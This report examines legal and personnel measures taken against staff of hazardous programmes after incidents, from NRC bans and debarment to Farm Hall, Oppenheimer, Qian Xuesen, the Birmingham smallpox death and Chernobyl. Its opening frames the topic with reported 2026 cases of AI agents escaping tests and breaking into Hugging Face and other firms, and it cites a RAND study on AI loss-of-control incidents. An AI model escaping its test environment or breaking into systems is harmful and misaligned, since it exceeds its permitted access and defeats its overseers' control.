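# Restricting and monitoring the staff of dangerous research programmes after a serious incident

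## What these measures are and when they are used

A personnel measure is an official act aimed at named people or a class of staff, rather than at a facility, product or company. Governments have taken such measures against nuclear physicists, reactor operators and microbiologists, sometimes after an accident and sometimes after a war. Each time, authorities face much the same question of what they may do to the people who ran the programme, and for what purpose. Possible measures range from ordering staff to keep their emails to imprisoning them for years.

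In this report, a serious incident is an event in which the people running a hazardous technology lose control of it and it causes, or nearly causes, grave harm. Examples include a reactor meltdown and the escape of a dangerous virus that, by luck, infects nobody.

The question became pressing for AI in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools) had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*. Nobody has shown that anyone at these frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, intended a break-in. Criminal laws that require intent may therefore not apply to the staff, which raises the question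 of what else an authority could do.

### The measures

The table lists the measures roughly from mildest to harshest. The entries on exclusion orders and debarment follow United States rules. The rest describe common practice, which varies widely between countries.

| Measure | Usual decision-maker | Usual duration | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation of records | Investigator, regulator or court | Until the inquiry and any lawsuit end | None; the event is reason enough |
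| Interview | Safety investigator, regulator or police | Hours, sometimes repeated | None, though compulsion needs a legal power |
| Suspension from duty | Employer | Weeks or months, during the inquiry | Suspicion, or simple precaution |
| Loss of security clearance | The agency that granted it | Indefinite | Unresolved doubt about the holder |
| Exclusion order | Regulator | Normally up to five years; permanent in grave cases | Normally, evidence of deliberate misconduct |
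| Debarment | Official of a funding agency | Generally up to three years | More probable than not |
| Continuing monitoring | Employer, under government rules | As long as the person has access | None to begin it |
| Travel restriction | Court or security ministry | Until trial, or open-ended | Risk of flight before a court; sometimes none |
| House arrest | Court; in some states, the executive | Weeks to years | Risk of flight or danger; sometimes an official's judgement |
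| Detention | Police, then a judge; in war, the military | Days before charge; in war, until release | Reasonable grounds for suspicion; in war, often none about the individual |
| Prosecution | Prosecutor, then a court | Months or years, then the sentence | Beyond reasonable doubt |

A safety investigation is an inquiry to find the causes of an incident and prevent another, and is separate from any inquiry into guilt. Its strongest tool is the compelled interview, in which the law obliges a person to answer, usually in return for limits on how the answers may be used. A security clearance is official permission to see secret information. Continuing monitoring is often done through a personnel reliability programme, which repeatedly checks the health, conduct and trustworthiness of people with access to dangerous material. Confinement means that the authority holds a person in a place he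 or she may not leave, and covers both house arrest and detention.

An exclusion order bars a person from a licensed activity for a set time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, sets out in its Enforcement Policy when it will issue one. The NRC normally acts against people who hold no licence of their own only if they commit deliberate misconduct (such as falsifying a document), break a rule that binds them directly, or behave in a way that leaves it without reasonable assurance that licensed work will be done properly. The length of a ban depends first on how significant the violation was and how much responsibility the person held. When both are high, the NRC starts from five years and can then shorten the ban or extend it, even permanently. It can also require notice before the person returns to licensed work, and require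 an employer who hires them to provide retraining or extra oversight.

When management failures such as poor training or inadequate procedures explain an employee's improper act, the NRC typically cites the company and takes no action against the employee. An employee who causes an accident through an honest mistake under a bad procedure is therefore unlikely to face NRC action. These terms come from an earlier version of the policy. The NRC (2026) revised it, including some of the guidance on individuals, with effect from 27 February 2026.

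The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* is a public list of named people, and an exclusion order stays on it for as long as the restriction lasts. In December 2024 the NRC barred a manager at Titan for three years over an instruction he had deliberately given a radiographer. It also cited a senior radiation technician at the Hatch nuclear plant who had copied old contamination surveys and presented them as new. In another case the NRC acted because a worker had failed to report questionable behaviour and had apparently taken part in crimes including vehicle hijacking, which it took as evidence that he could not be trusted. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated actions in 2025, against 73 the year before, but that includes actions against companies as well as people.

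Even the shorter bans are serious for the person concerned. When the NRC asked for comments on allowing bans of less than a year, it conceded that a longer ban "can have a significant effect on the responsible individual's livelihood" (ExchangeMonitor, 2014). At the time, the NRC usually chose between a written notice of violation and a one-year ban.

Debarment is a ban on receiving government grants or contracts. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an agency official sends the person a notice with reasons, the person has 30 days to contest it, and the ban starts only after the official has decided. The agency must prove a cause for debarment by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). The person must then show that they are "presently responsible" and that a ban is unnecessary. The listed causes are mostly fraud, false statements and wilful breach of the terms of an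 agreement, with a catch-all for anything else serious enough to affect present responsibility. A laboratory accident without dishonesty would have to fall under the catch-all.

The same rules also allow suspension from federal funding, which takes effect immediately. Suspension needs only "adequate evidence", a lower standard that requires only a reasonable belief. It lapses after 12 months, or 18 if a prosecutor asks for more time, unless legal or debarment proceedings have begun.

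A more severe measure does not necessarily require more proof. A court must find an engineer guilty beyond reasonable doubt before imprisoning her. A ministry may not need any finding about her conduct to bar her from leaving the country, and an army that interns her after a war may need to know only who she is and what she worked on.

### Four purposes

Authorities use these measures to find the cause of an incident, prevent another, keep knowledge from spreading, or punish. Officials often fail to distinguish these purposes, even though the same measure needs a different justification for each.

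Suppose a university laboratory is altering a bird-flu virus when an air filter fails and a technician falls ill. The head of the laboratory, a foreign national who wrote the safety procedure, has a ticket home for the following week, and the health ministry takes her passport.

If the ministry wants to find the cause, it needs her, whether or not she is guilty, because she knows things that aren't in any record, such as why the laboratory changed its filter supplier. This justification for keeping her in the country no longer applies once investigators have interviewed her, and it is weak from the start if she offers to answer their questions by video from abroad.

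Holding the researcher's passport to prevent a repeat of the incident needs a different justification. She could run the same experiment in the same way in the building down the road, so an exclusion order would address that danger better. To hold her passport on this ground, the ministry would need some reason to think that she will restart the work abroad, and evidence that the fault lay in her own conduct and would recur wherever she worked. If the filter was defective when it arrived, the ministry has neither.

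If a ministry takes a researcher's passport after an accident because it worries that she will carry the method to another country, the accident is irrelevant to the argument. Her careful deputy knows the same method, so he would have to hand in his passport too. The restriction has no natural end date, because neither of them will forget the method. The ministry also has to show that few others know it. If the team published the method last year, keeping the two of them in the country would not stop it from spreading.

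Punishing a staff member has the strictest legal requirements, because the state must charge her with an offence, prove it and let a court set the penalty. A court can take her passport before the trial, but the purpose then is to make sure she attends, and the judge must consider how likely she is to flee.

Some American rules formally separate protection from punishment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), agencies may debar or suspend a contractor only to protect the government's interests, and they must first give the contractor due process. They may not use debarment as a punishment, although it may feel like one to a scientist who loses her grants.

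The NRC separates fact from blame when it writes up an inspection. Its Enforcement Manual lets an inspector record that a radiographer said he knew he needed an alarming dosimeter, a device that warns of radiation, and then failed to switch it on. The inspector may not write that he "deliberately" failed to. Conclusions about intent normally wait for a separate investigation and a conference with the people involved. The manual also allows the NRC to hold back its own action while the Justice Department considers a prosecution, so as not to damage the criminal case. This can delay protective measures, but unless there are special circumstances, the NRC must issue any exclusion order within five years of the violation.

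The tension between finding causes and punishing people is the more awkward one in practice. People who expect a prosecutor to read their answers have good reason to say little, and they are often the only ones who know what happened. A compelled interview is meant to get those answers, but it may make some of what the person admits unusable in court.

Punishment has received considerable attention in the debate over AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models with the intention of committing a crime. Even if that standard rules out prosecuting most laboratory staff, it doesn't determine whether they should be interviewed, excluded or monitored, because none of these measures depends on criminal intent.

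### Individuals and classes, incidents and routine

A class measure applies to everyone with a certain job, nationality or level of access, whereas an individual measure depends on something about one person, such as what she did, what she knows or whether she is likely to flee. Class measures are quick to impose because the authority need not accuse anybody. They are also hard to contest, because proving that she did nothing wrong does not help a scientist's case.

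China's travel rules for AI staff apply to a whole class of people and were not prompted by an accident. Since early 2026 the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September it had also begun requiring the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to unnamed sources in *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The aim is to stop know-how from reaching the United States. These approval requirements differ from exit bans, which are official refusals to let a person leave the country. Separate Chinese rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and cover cases ranging from criminal investigations to possible violations of industrial and technological security.

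The United States has its own class rule, the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, the law treats the release as an export, and the company may need a licence before a foreign colleague can read a document. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American AI laboratories can protect national security and still recruit foreign researchers if they vet people based on the risk each one presents. Such vetting, like a personnel reliability programme, covers a whole class of staff but ends in decisions about individuals, so the line between individual and class measures is not always sharp.

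Vetting is also routine, since it starts when a person takes the job and doesn't depend on an incident. A measure taken in response to an incident should end when investigators have found the cause or the danger has passed. But somebody must first decide that an incident has occurred, and for AI there has been no agreed basis for deciding this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, looked at cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It found no clear thresholds for when such a case should trigger an emergency response. It also urged governments to set up disclosure channels and whistleblower safeguards for developers' employees, which would treat staff as a source of warning. Harsh measures against staff could discourage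 such warnings if people come to think that reporting a near miss will end their careers.

Official action after an incident often does not reach any named person. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that in October 2026 California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The subpoena binds the company, and would lead to a personnel measure only if investigators went on to summon particular engineers or managers.

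### What came before the measure

Many of the best-known cases began with something other than an accident. The exceptions include the 1978 smallpox death in Birmingham, England, and the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. German nuclear scientists were confined in 1945 after a war. Political suspicion led to the American loyalty hearings of the following decade, and the collapse of the Soviet Union led to the efforts to keep its weapons scientists at home after 1991. Suspected espionage prompted the 1999 inquiry at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the murders by anthrax letter in 2001 prompted the investigation of American biologists. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, had deliberately breached research ethics.

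These origins limit what we can learn from the cases. A victor interns enemy physicists to learn what they know and keep it from rivals, and has little interest in whether they were careless in the laboratory. Such a case is evidence of how well confinement stops knowledge from spreading, but not of whether barring an operator makes another release less likely. The criminal investigations are more useful for judging the harm to staff, since searching for one culprit among many colleagues puts innocent people under suspicion, and that would also happen after an accident.

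The AI break-ins of 2026 are harder to classify. The companies describe them as inadvertent results of testing, which would make them accidents. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and alleges that it knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment and that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. If a court accepts that account, the closer precedents may be the cases in which someone knowingly broke a rule.

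## Confinement and loyalty hearings of nuclear and rocket scientists, 1945–1955

Britain confined ten German scientists in 1945 without accusing any of them of an accident or a crime. Most had worked on Germany's wartime uranium research. Allied officers wanted to learn how close they had come to an atomic bomb and to keep them out of Soviet hands. Over the next ten years the United States acted against two of its own leading scientists, mainly by withdrawing their security clearances. They were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that built the bomb, and Qian Xuesen (also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen), a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

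### Farm Hall

The Alsos Mission, an American-led intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies into Germany, rounded up the ten men in the spring of 1945. They included Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project; Otto Hahn, a discoverer of nuclear fission; Walther Gerlach, who administered the project at the end of the war; and Kurt Diebner, who had run a reactor group for the army. Max von Laue had never worked on the project, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). Rittner, the British major in charge of the group, noted in *Operation "Epsilon"* (1945) that Laue could not understand why the Allies were holding him.

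Rittner's orders were to treat the men as guests and let nobody contact them without permission from headquarters. For two months he moved them through France and Belgium. At a detention centre near Versailles, codenamed Dustbin, they slept on camp beds and complained that the Allies were treating them as war criminals. The Supreme Commander had just forbidden special treatment for captured Germans, after newspapers described how well Hermann Göring was living. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) notes that the group flew to England on 3 July and moved into Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge that the British Secret Service used for training agents. It describes the conditions there as comfortable.

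Rittner cites no statute, warrant or charge in his account of these weeks. He relied on parole, a promise from each man not to leave the house and its grounds, and warned that if anyone tried to escape or send a message, all of them would lose much of their liberty. In Belgium he worried that the words "Special Detention Centre" in the camp's official name would lead Swiss or Red Cross representatives to come and claim a right to enter. Paul Harteck, a chemist in the group, said in July that they had no legal position because the British had to keep them hidden. When he asked whether the British could simply order them to stay, Heisenberg said that of course they could.

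Heisenberg was probably right about English law. The Crown could intern enemy nationals under the royal prerogative (powers it holds without an act of Parliament), and had interned around 30,000 people that way in 1940. In 1946 the Court of Appeal refused to free another German internee, Kuechenmeister, because Britain was still formally at war with Germany. The legal basis for detention at Farm Hall was therefore the men's nationality and the state of war, and would not apply to a country's own citizens in peacetime.

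The men ate ordinary army rations cooked by German prisoners of war. They lectured to one another and, in Belgium, took apart and repaired a broken piano. They could not bear the lack of news from home. Diebner's wife and son lived in a town about to come under Soviet occupation, and he threatened to escape and then to kill himself. Rittner told him that his past hardly entitled him to a favour. Heisenberg then pointed out that Mrs Diebner had worked with her husband and knew about everyone's research, so it would be unfortunate if the Russians got her. Rittner passed this on, and the Allies moved the family.

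Rittner had asked for hidden microphones on the day he took charge. Technicians put them in every bedroom and living room the scientists used at Farm Hall. On 6 July Diebner wondered aloud whether the house had microphones. Heisenberg laughed and said he did not think the British knew "the real Gestapo methods".

A month later, on 6 August, Rittner told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* reproduces much of the talk that followed. Heisenberg did not believe the news. Diebner said they had always thought one bomb would take two years. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn replied that he didn't believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Later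 that night Erich Bagge told Diebner that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

Gerlach went to his room and sobbed. When Hahn came up to comfort him, Gerlach warned that they must not say in front of the two Englishmen that they should have done more, because some things could be discussed only among themselves. On 8 August the ten scientists agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work, which said that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Physics Today notes that the memorandum differs in some respects from their secretly recorded conversations. Laue later called the agreed story the *Lesart*, or reading.

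The recordings also show that Heisenberg's first attempt to explain the American bomb to his colleagues was badly wrong. In a later lecture at Farm Hall, he correctly calculated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that will explode. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, took this as proof that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb, because he could have found the answer earlier if he had tried. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports Bethe's reading with approval, but rejects the suggestion that Heisenberg had wanted Allied scientists to give up the bomb as well.

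Much of this would not have come out in an interview, where the scientists would probably have said something close to the memorandum of 8 August. In June Heisenberg had told Rittner that the captured documents understated the progress of the German experiments, and had begged to discuss them with British and American scientists. Anyone who believed him might have overrated the project.

The Allies had already answered their most urgent question, whether Germany had a bomb. In late 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of Alsos, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that it did not. The Farm Hall recordings mostly added evidence about what the detained German scientists knew and wanted, and even that evidence is disputed. The British transcribed only the passages they thought important and then wiped the discs for reuse, and most of the German wording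 is lost. Some writers have used the transcripts to present Heisenberg as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb, and others to present him as the moral equal of the worst Nazis.

The most valuable passages also date from the first six weeks. By late September the weekly reports contained almost nothing of technical interest, and the British officers spent their time calming the detainees. Britain could have sent the men home in the autumn if its only purpose had been to listen to them.

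Britain also held the ten German scientists at Farm Hall to prevent the Soviet Union and France from recruiting them, which interviews alone could not have done. Rittner thought that Heisenberg sincerely wanted to work with the British and Americans, but recorded that Heisenberg had spoken of going over to the Russians. It is harder to say how much this detention helped, because Soviet physicists tested a bomb in 1949 with help from other Germans and, more importantly, from spies inside the American project.

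The release followed a decision about where the men would work, not a finding about their conduct. According to *Bruno Touschek in Germany after the War* (2019), the Western Allies spent those six months planning the reconstruction of Europe and left the future of German science undecided. The National Archives catalogue entry *Operation "Epsilon"* lists discussions between the British physicist Patrick Blackett and the detainees in September and October. By then Heisenberg was threatening to withdraw his parole unless somebody looked after his wife and children, and the others were ready to do the same. That would have forced the British to put armed guards around a house they were trying to keep secret. The scientists offered in a memorandum to accept political limits on their research. On 3 January 1946 Britain flew them back to Germany, and Hahn and Heisenberg rebuilt their institutes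 at Göttingen, in the British zone.

### Recruitment and forced removal

The United States hired most of the German engineers it wanted. Its army programme, first called Overcast and then Paperclip, brought roughly 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to America over the following years. Wernher von Braun and his rocket team went to Fort Bliss in Texas on short contracts. At first they lived in army custody without visas, could not leave the base unescorted, and had to leave their families in Germany. Their families began joining them in late 1946, and many of the recruits later became citizens. Von Braun's team later built the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. Officials compromised morally by softening or overlooking the Nazi records of people they wanted, including some who had worked at a rocket factory that used slave labour.

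The Soviet Union also offered specialists contracts in its zone of Germany, but then used force. Before dawn on 22 October 1946, soldiers and security police went to the homes of more than 2,000 specialists and put them on trains to the Soviet Union, with their families and often their furniture. The authorities sent some of the rocket engineers to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. Soviet designers asked them for studies and calculations but kept them away from the main programme. As the Germans became less useful, the authorities moved those with sensitive knowledge to unclassified work for a year or more, so that their knowledge would be out of date when they went home. Nearly all had returned to Germany by the late 1950s.

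The Soviet authorities took the German specialists' families along with them, which avoided the separation that had made the men at Farm Hall so restless but also gave the authorities a hold over the specialists. The Soviet Union got several years of technical help through forced removal, while the United States got whole careers through Paperclip because the engineers had good reasons to stay once the army stopped guarding them.

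### The clearance hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer

Someone who loses a security clearance can live where he likes and still knows what he has learned, but he has no further access to secret papers, meetings and laboratories. A weapons scientist will usually lose his job as well. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, had to consider a person's "character, associations, and loyalty". In 1953 President Eisenhower ordered that every federal appointment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", which in practice meant that the employee had to remove any doubt.

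Oppenheimer was by then a consultant to the AEC. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the senior staff member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets. On 21 December the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told him they were suspending his clearance. He could resign quietly or ask for a hearing, and he chose the hearing.

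Nichols's letter contained 24 allegations against Oppenheimer. Nearly all concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before 1946, and the AEC had known much of this when it cleared him in 1947. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and kept opposing it after President Truman ordered work to proceed. The most damaging charge concerned his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had told him during the war of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before telling security officers, and then gave them a false account to protect Chevalier.

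In August 1943 Boris Pash, an army security officer, questioned Oppenheimer in a room with a hidden microphone, so the government had a record of exactly what he said. The army also opened his mail during the war. While he was preparing for his 1954 security hearing, the FBI tapped his telephone at Princeton and sent reports to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that covered Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers.

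The hearing opened on 12 April 1954 and lasted almost four weeks. Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired the three-member board, which also included the businessman Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. The AEC called the proceeding an inquiry, but its lawyer, Roger Robb, acted as a prosecutor. He read to Oppenheimer from Pash's recording, which the defence had not seen, and asked why he had lied. "Because I was an idiot," Oppenheimer said. The board had spent the week before the hearing reading FBI files with Robb, and had refused when Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked to join them. Garrison had no clearance, so he had to leave the room whenever secret matters came up.

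General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and received Rittner's reports from Farm Hall, cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 over the objections of security officers. He later testified that Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would not clear him in 1954 under the Atomic Energy Act as he read it. Oppenheimer's past was much the same in both years, so his clearance could depend on which standard was applied.

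On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. Gray and Morgan found that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but they objected to his disregard for the security system, his susceptibility to influence, his conduct over the hydrogen bomb and his lack of candour. Evans dissented, arguing that the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 and that he was now less of a risk than he had been then.

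Nichols then sent the commissioners a recommendation that Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw. It relied much less on the hydrogen bomb and more on whether he had told the truth. On 29 June the Commission voted four to one against him. The majority cited defects of character and his associations, and said they were not penalising him for his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the five, dissented. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the next day, so the AEC could have ended his access by letting the contract lapse.

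Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's weapons laboratories, vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) explains that the AEC had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations, and that more evidence of bias in that process had since emerged. Granholm also concluded in the order that the case had less to do with protecting secrets than with discrediting Oppenheimer in the debate over nuclear weapons policy. The order was not a new clearance review, and it left open whether a fair board would have restored his access.

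Los Alamos National Laboratory, in its account of the order, attributes the 1954 ruling to Oppenheimer's progressive associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and stresses that he had not mishandled secrets. This explanation fits the board's reasoning better than it fits the Commission's published opinion, although the commissioners' motives may well have differed from what they wrote. The Chevalier affair was a real lapse, and an agency could reasonably hesitate over a consultant who had lied to its investigators. But the lie was ten years old and the AEC had long known about it, so it does not explain well why the agency acted in 1953.

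It is hard to see how revoking Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954 improved security. He still knew the secrets, and the hearing board itself had concluded that he could keep them. The government lost his advice, and hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest. Oppenheimer stayed in the United States and directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966.

### Qian Xuesen and the cost of restriction

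Qian did leave. He had come to the United States as a student in 1935 and belonged to the group at Caltech that founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to the university's account, GALCIT's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*. Macmillan's *Qian Xuesen*, a textbook profile, says the government cleared him for secret military work in 1942 and sent him to Germany at the end of the war to interview Nazi scientists. So he helped question the German rocket engineers before the United States hired them.

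In June 1950 the army withdrew the rocket scientist Tsien Hsue-shen's security clearance. The FBI believed that he had belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s, which he denied. Much of his research was classified, so he could no longer do it, and he announced that he would go back to China. Customs officers seized his crates of books and papers, and immigration officers arrested him as he was about to leave. In *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, his former teacher Theodore von Kármán recalls that they kept him in custody for two weeks and that the government then kept him from leaving the country for five years.

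The immigration service wanted to deport Qian as an alien Communist and obtained an order to do so in 1951. Defence officials thought he knew too much to be allowed into Communist China, so the government did not carry out the order. Qian could not leave the Los Angeles area without permission, and FBI agents tapped his telephone, opened his mail and followed his family. "Travel restriction with heavy surveillance" is a more exact description than "house arrest", the term Qi uses in *Qian Xuesen*, because Qian went on teaching at Caltech and published a well-regarded book on engineering cybernetics in 1954.

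The restriction ended for reasons unrelated to any danger he posed. The South China Morning Post's *US outcast who founded missile programme* describes a deal between Beijing and Washington after five years, and Qi writes that the United States let him go in exchange for American pilots captured during the Korean War. He sailed in September 1955 with his wife and two children.

China set up a missile research academy under the defence ministry in 1956, and Qian became its first director. He recruited and taught engineers, many of whom had never seen a missile. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960, fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. The 1960 missile was a copy of a Soviet design, and Soviet advisers had helped to build it before Moscow withdrew them that summer. Qian contributed his ability to organise a large programme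 and to judge which technical paths were worth following, which a search of his luggage could not have taken from him.

Some later accusations against Qian were exaggerated. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing claimed that he had worked on the American Titan missile and taken its technology to China. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, points out that the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, the month after Qian left. Withdrawing his clearance did have some effect. It had kept him away from new secret work since 1950, so by 1955 his knowledge of American military projects was five years old. The Soviet Union used the same method with its German specialists, who also had to wait until their knowledge was out of date.

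Dan Kimball, who as a senior Navy official had tried to stop Qian from leaving in 1950, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". On this view, the restriction caused the loss it was meant to prevent. Qian had a professorship at Caltech and had applied for American citizenship in 1949, which suggests he had not then settled on leaving. He decided to go within weeks of losing his clearance. Von Kármán writes that by 1955 Qian was bitter about what he felt was unjust treatment.

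Others think he would have gone anyway. He had visited China in 1947, his elderly father still lived there, and friends were urging him to come home and help the new government. At first he spoke of a visit, but he also gave signs that he meant to stay for good. Chinese accounts often portray him as a patriot who had always planned to return, though most were written after he became a national hero. Harsh treatment was not necessary to produce such a loss, since his friend Guo Yonghuai, whom the United States had never arrested, gave up a post at Cornell in 1956 and returned to China to work on its missiles and nuclear weapons.

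The two views disagree about what Qian would have done if he had kept his clearance, and nobody can settle that now. They differ less about what followed once the army withdrew it. If he was determined to leave in 1950, holding him delayed his return by five years, but for most of that time China was fighting in Korea or recovering from the war, and had no missile programme for him to run. If he was undecided, five years of surveillance gave him good reason to go. Either way, the United States gained little by holding him, and could not do so indefinitely, because the government had neither convicted him of anything nor offered him work that would make him want to stay.

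Not every scientist who loses a clearance is likely to take their knowledge to a rival country. Oppenheimer, for example, was an American with no wish to live elsewhere. The risk is greatest when a restriction stops scientists from using their knowledge and they have a home and a welcome in a rival country. Qian was in this position in 1950. Officials thought his expertise too valuable to let him leave, but they had also stopped him from doing the work that required it.

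## Staff held responsible for accidents, from the 1978 smallpox death to Fukushima

The people who ran the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, the reactors at Chernobyl and Davis-Besse, and the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi came under suspicion because something had gone badly wrong where they were in charge. Oppenheimer and Qian had not caused an accident, so these cases are better evidence than theirs of what an authority gains by acting against staff after a serious incident, and of how easily it can blame the wrong people or only some of those responsible.

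### The Birmingham smallpox laboratory

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox virus. She fell ill on 11 August 1978. A doctor mistook her rash for a drug reaction, and she did not reach hospital until 24 August (Shooter, 1980, *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*). Henry Bedson, the virologist in charge of the laboratory, examined her samples himself that evening. Parker died on 11 September, the last person known to have died of smallpox.

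Health officials isolated people who might have caught the virus. They quarantined Bedson at his home as a precaution against infection, not because of his conduct, and reporters gathered outside. On 30 August the government asked R. A. Shooter, a microbiologist, to lead an investigation. Bedson died by suicide on 6 September. No authority had charged him with anything. Shooter wrote that Bedson had been acutely concerned about Parker's illness and about the reaction of the press and public. Because of his death, Shooter's team never questioned the person responsible for the laboratory's safety.

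The team's findings about Bedson were mixed. He had rigorously kept up vaccination for everyone with access to his department, but nobody had offered it to staff on other floors. Parker's last vaccination was in 1966. Teaching and administration had left Bedson little time to supervise the smallpox work, and his staff departed in several ways from the written rules on containing the virus. They were also working much faster than before, because the World Health Organization (WHO) had decided that the laboratory must stop smallpox research by the end of the year. After 22 new strains arrived in May, the pace rose perhaps tenfold.

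Both WHO and the health department had allowed the laboratory to operate. WHO inspectors visited in May, told Bedson they were concerned about missing safety measures, and let the work continue. The health department had approved the laboratory in 1976 on the advice of its Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group. Bedson belonged to that group, as did four of the six members of Shooter's team, who therefore had to judge a decision by their own committee.

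Shooter reached no definite conclusion about how the virus got to Parker, and the route is still unknown. His team looked closely at the badly sealed service ducts between the floors. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, then prosecuted the university. Expert witnesses disputed that the virus had travelled through the air, and in 1979 the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons.

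The government received Shooter's report in December 1978 and sent an advance copy to the head of a trade union, according to Hansard (1979). It did not publish the report until July 1980, after lawyers had confirmed that no legal obstacle remained. The report was meant to prevent another escape, but legal proceedings that established no fault delayed its publication for a year and a half. Officials had meanwhile begun to act on some of its recommendations. The number of British laboratories holding smallpox virus had also fallen from three in the summer of 1978 to one by the time of the report, a change that did not depend on deciding who was to blame.

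### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of its turbine generator. In August, Soviet scientists went to Vienna to explain the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), their leader, Valery Legasov, said that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators". The IAEA's safety advisers found the Soviet account plausible, but they had no means of checking the rules that the operators had supposedly broken.

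A Soviet court tried six men over the Chernobyl accident in July 1987. It sentenced three of them to ten years in a labour camp: the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov; its chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin; and Fomin's deputy, Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test that led to the accident. The other three received between two and five years. Two of the men who had been at the controls, Alexander Akimov and Leonid Toptunov, had already died of radiation sickness. The Communist Party leadership dismissed several senior officials and a deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor, but no designer stood trial.

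Five years later, after two Soviet committees had re-examined the accident, the same advisers revised their account. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, put much more weight on the reactor's design. The cooling water absorbed neutrons, so the chain reaction could speed up when the water turned to steam. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators dropped fully raised rods to shut the reactor down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and increased the reaction there. Pressing the emergency button could therefore make things worse, and the rods took 18 seconds to go fully in.

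Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief engineering organisation told other plants that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did.

Several of the violations alleged against the Chernobyl operators broke no rule. Nothing prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, or running all eight main pumps at once. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures required operators to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. The operators did let the reactivity margin fall below the permitted level. This margin measures how much absorbing power the control rods still have in the core. But the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators also did not understand how a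 low margin affected the reactor's stability.

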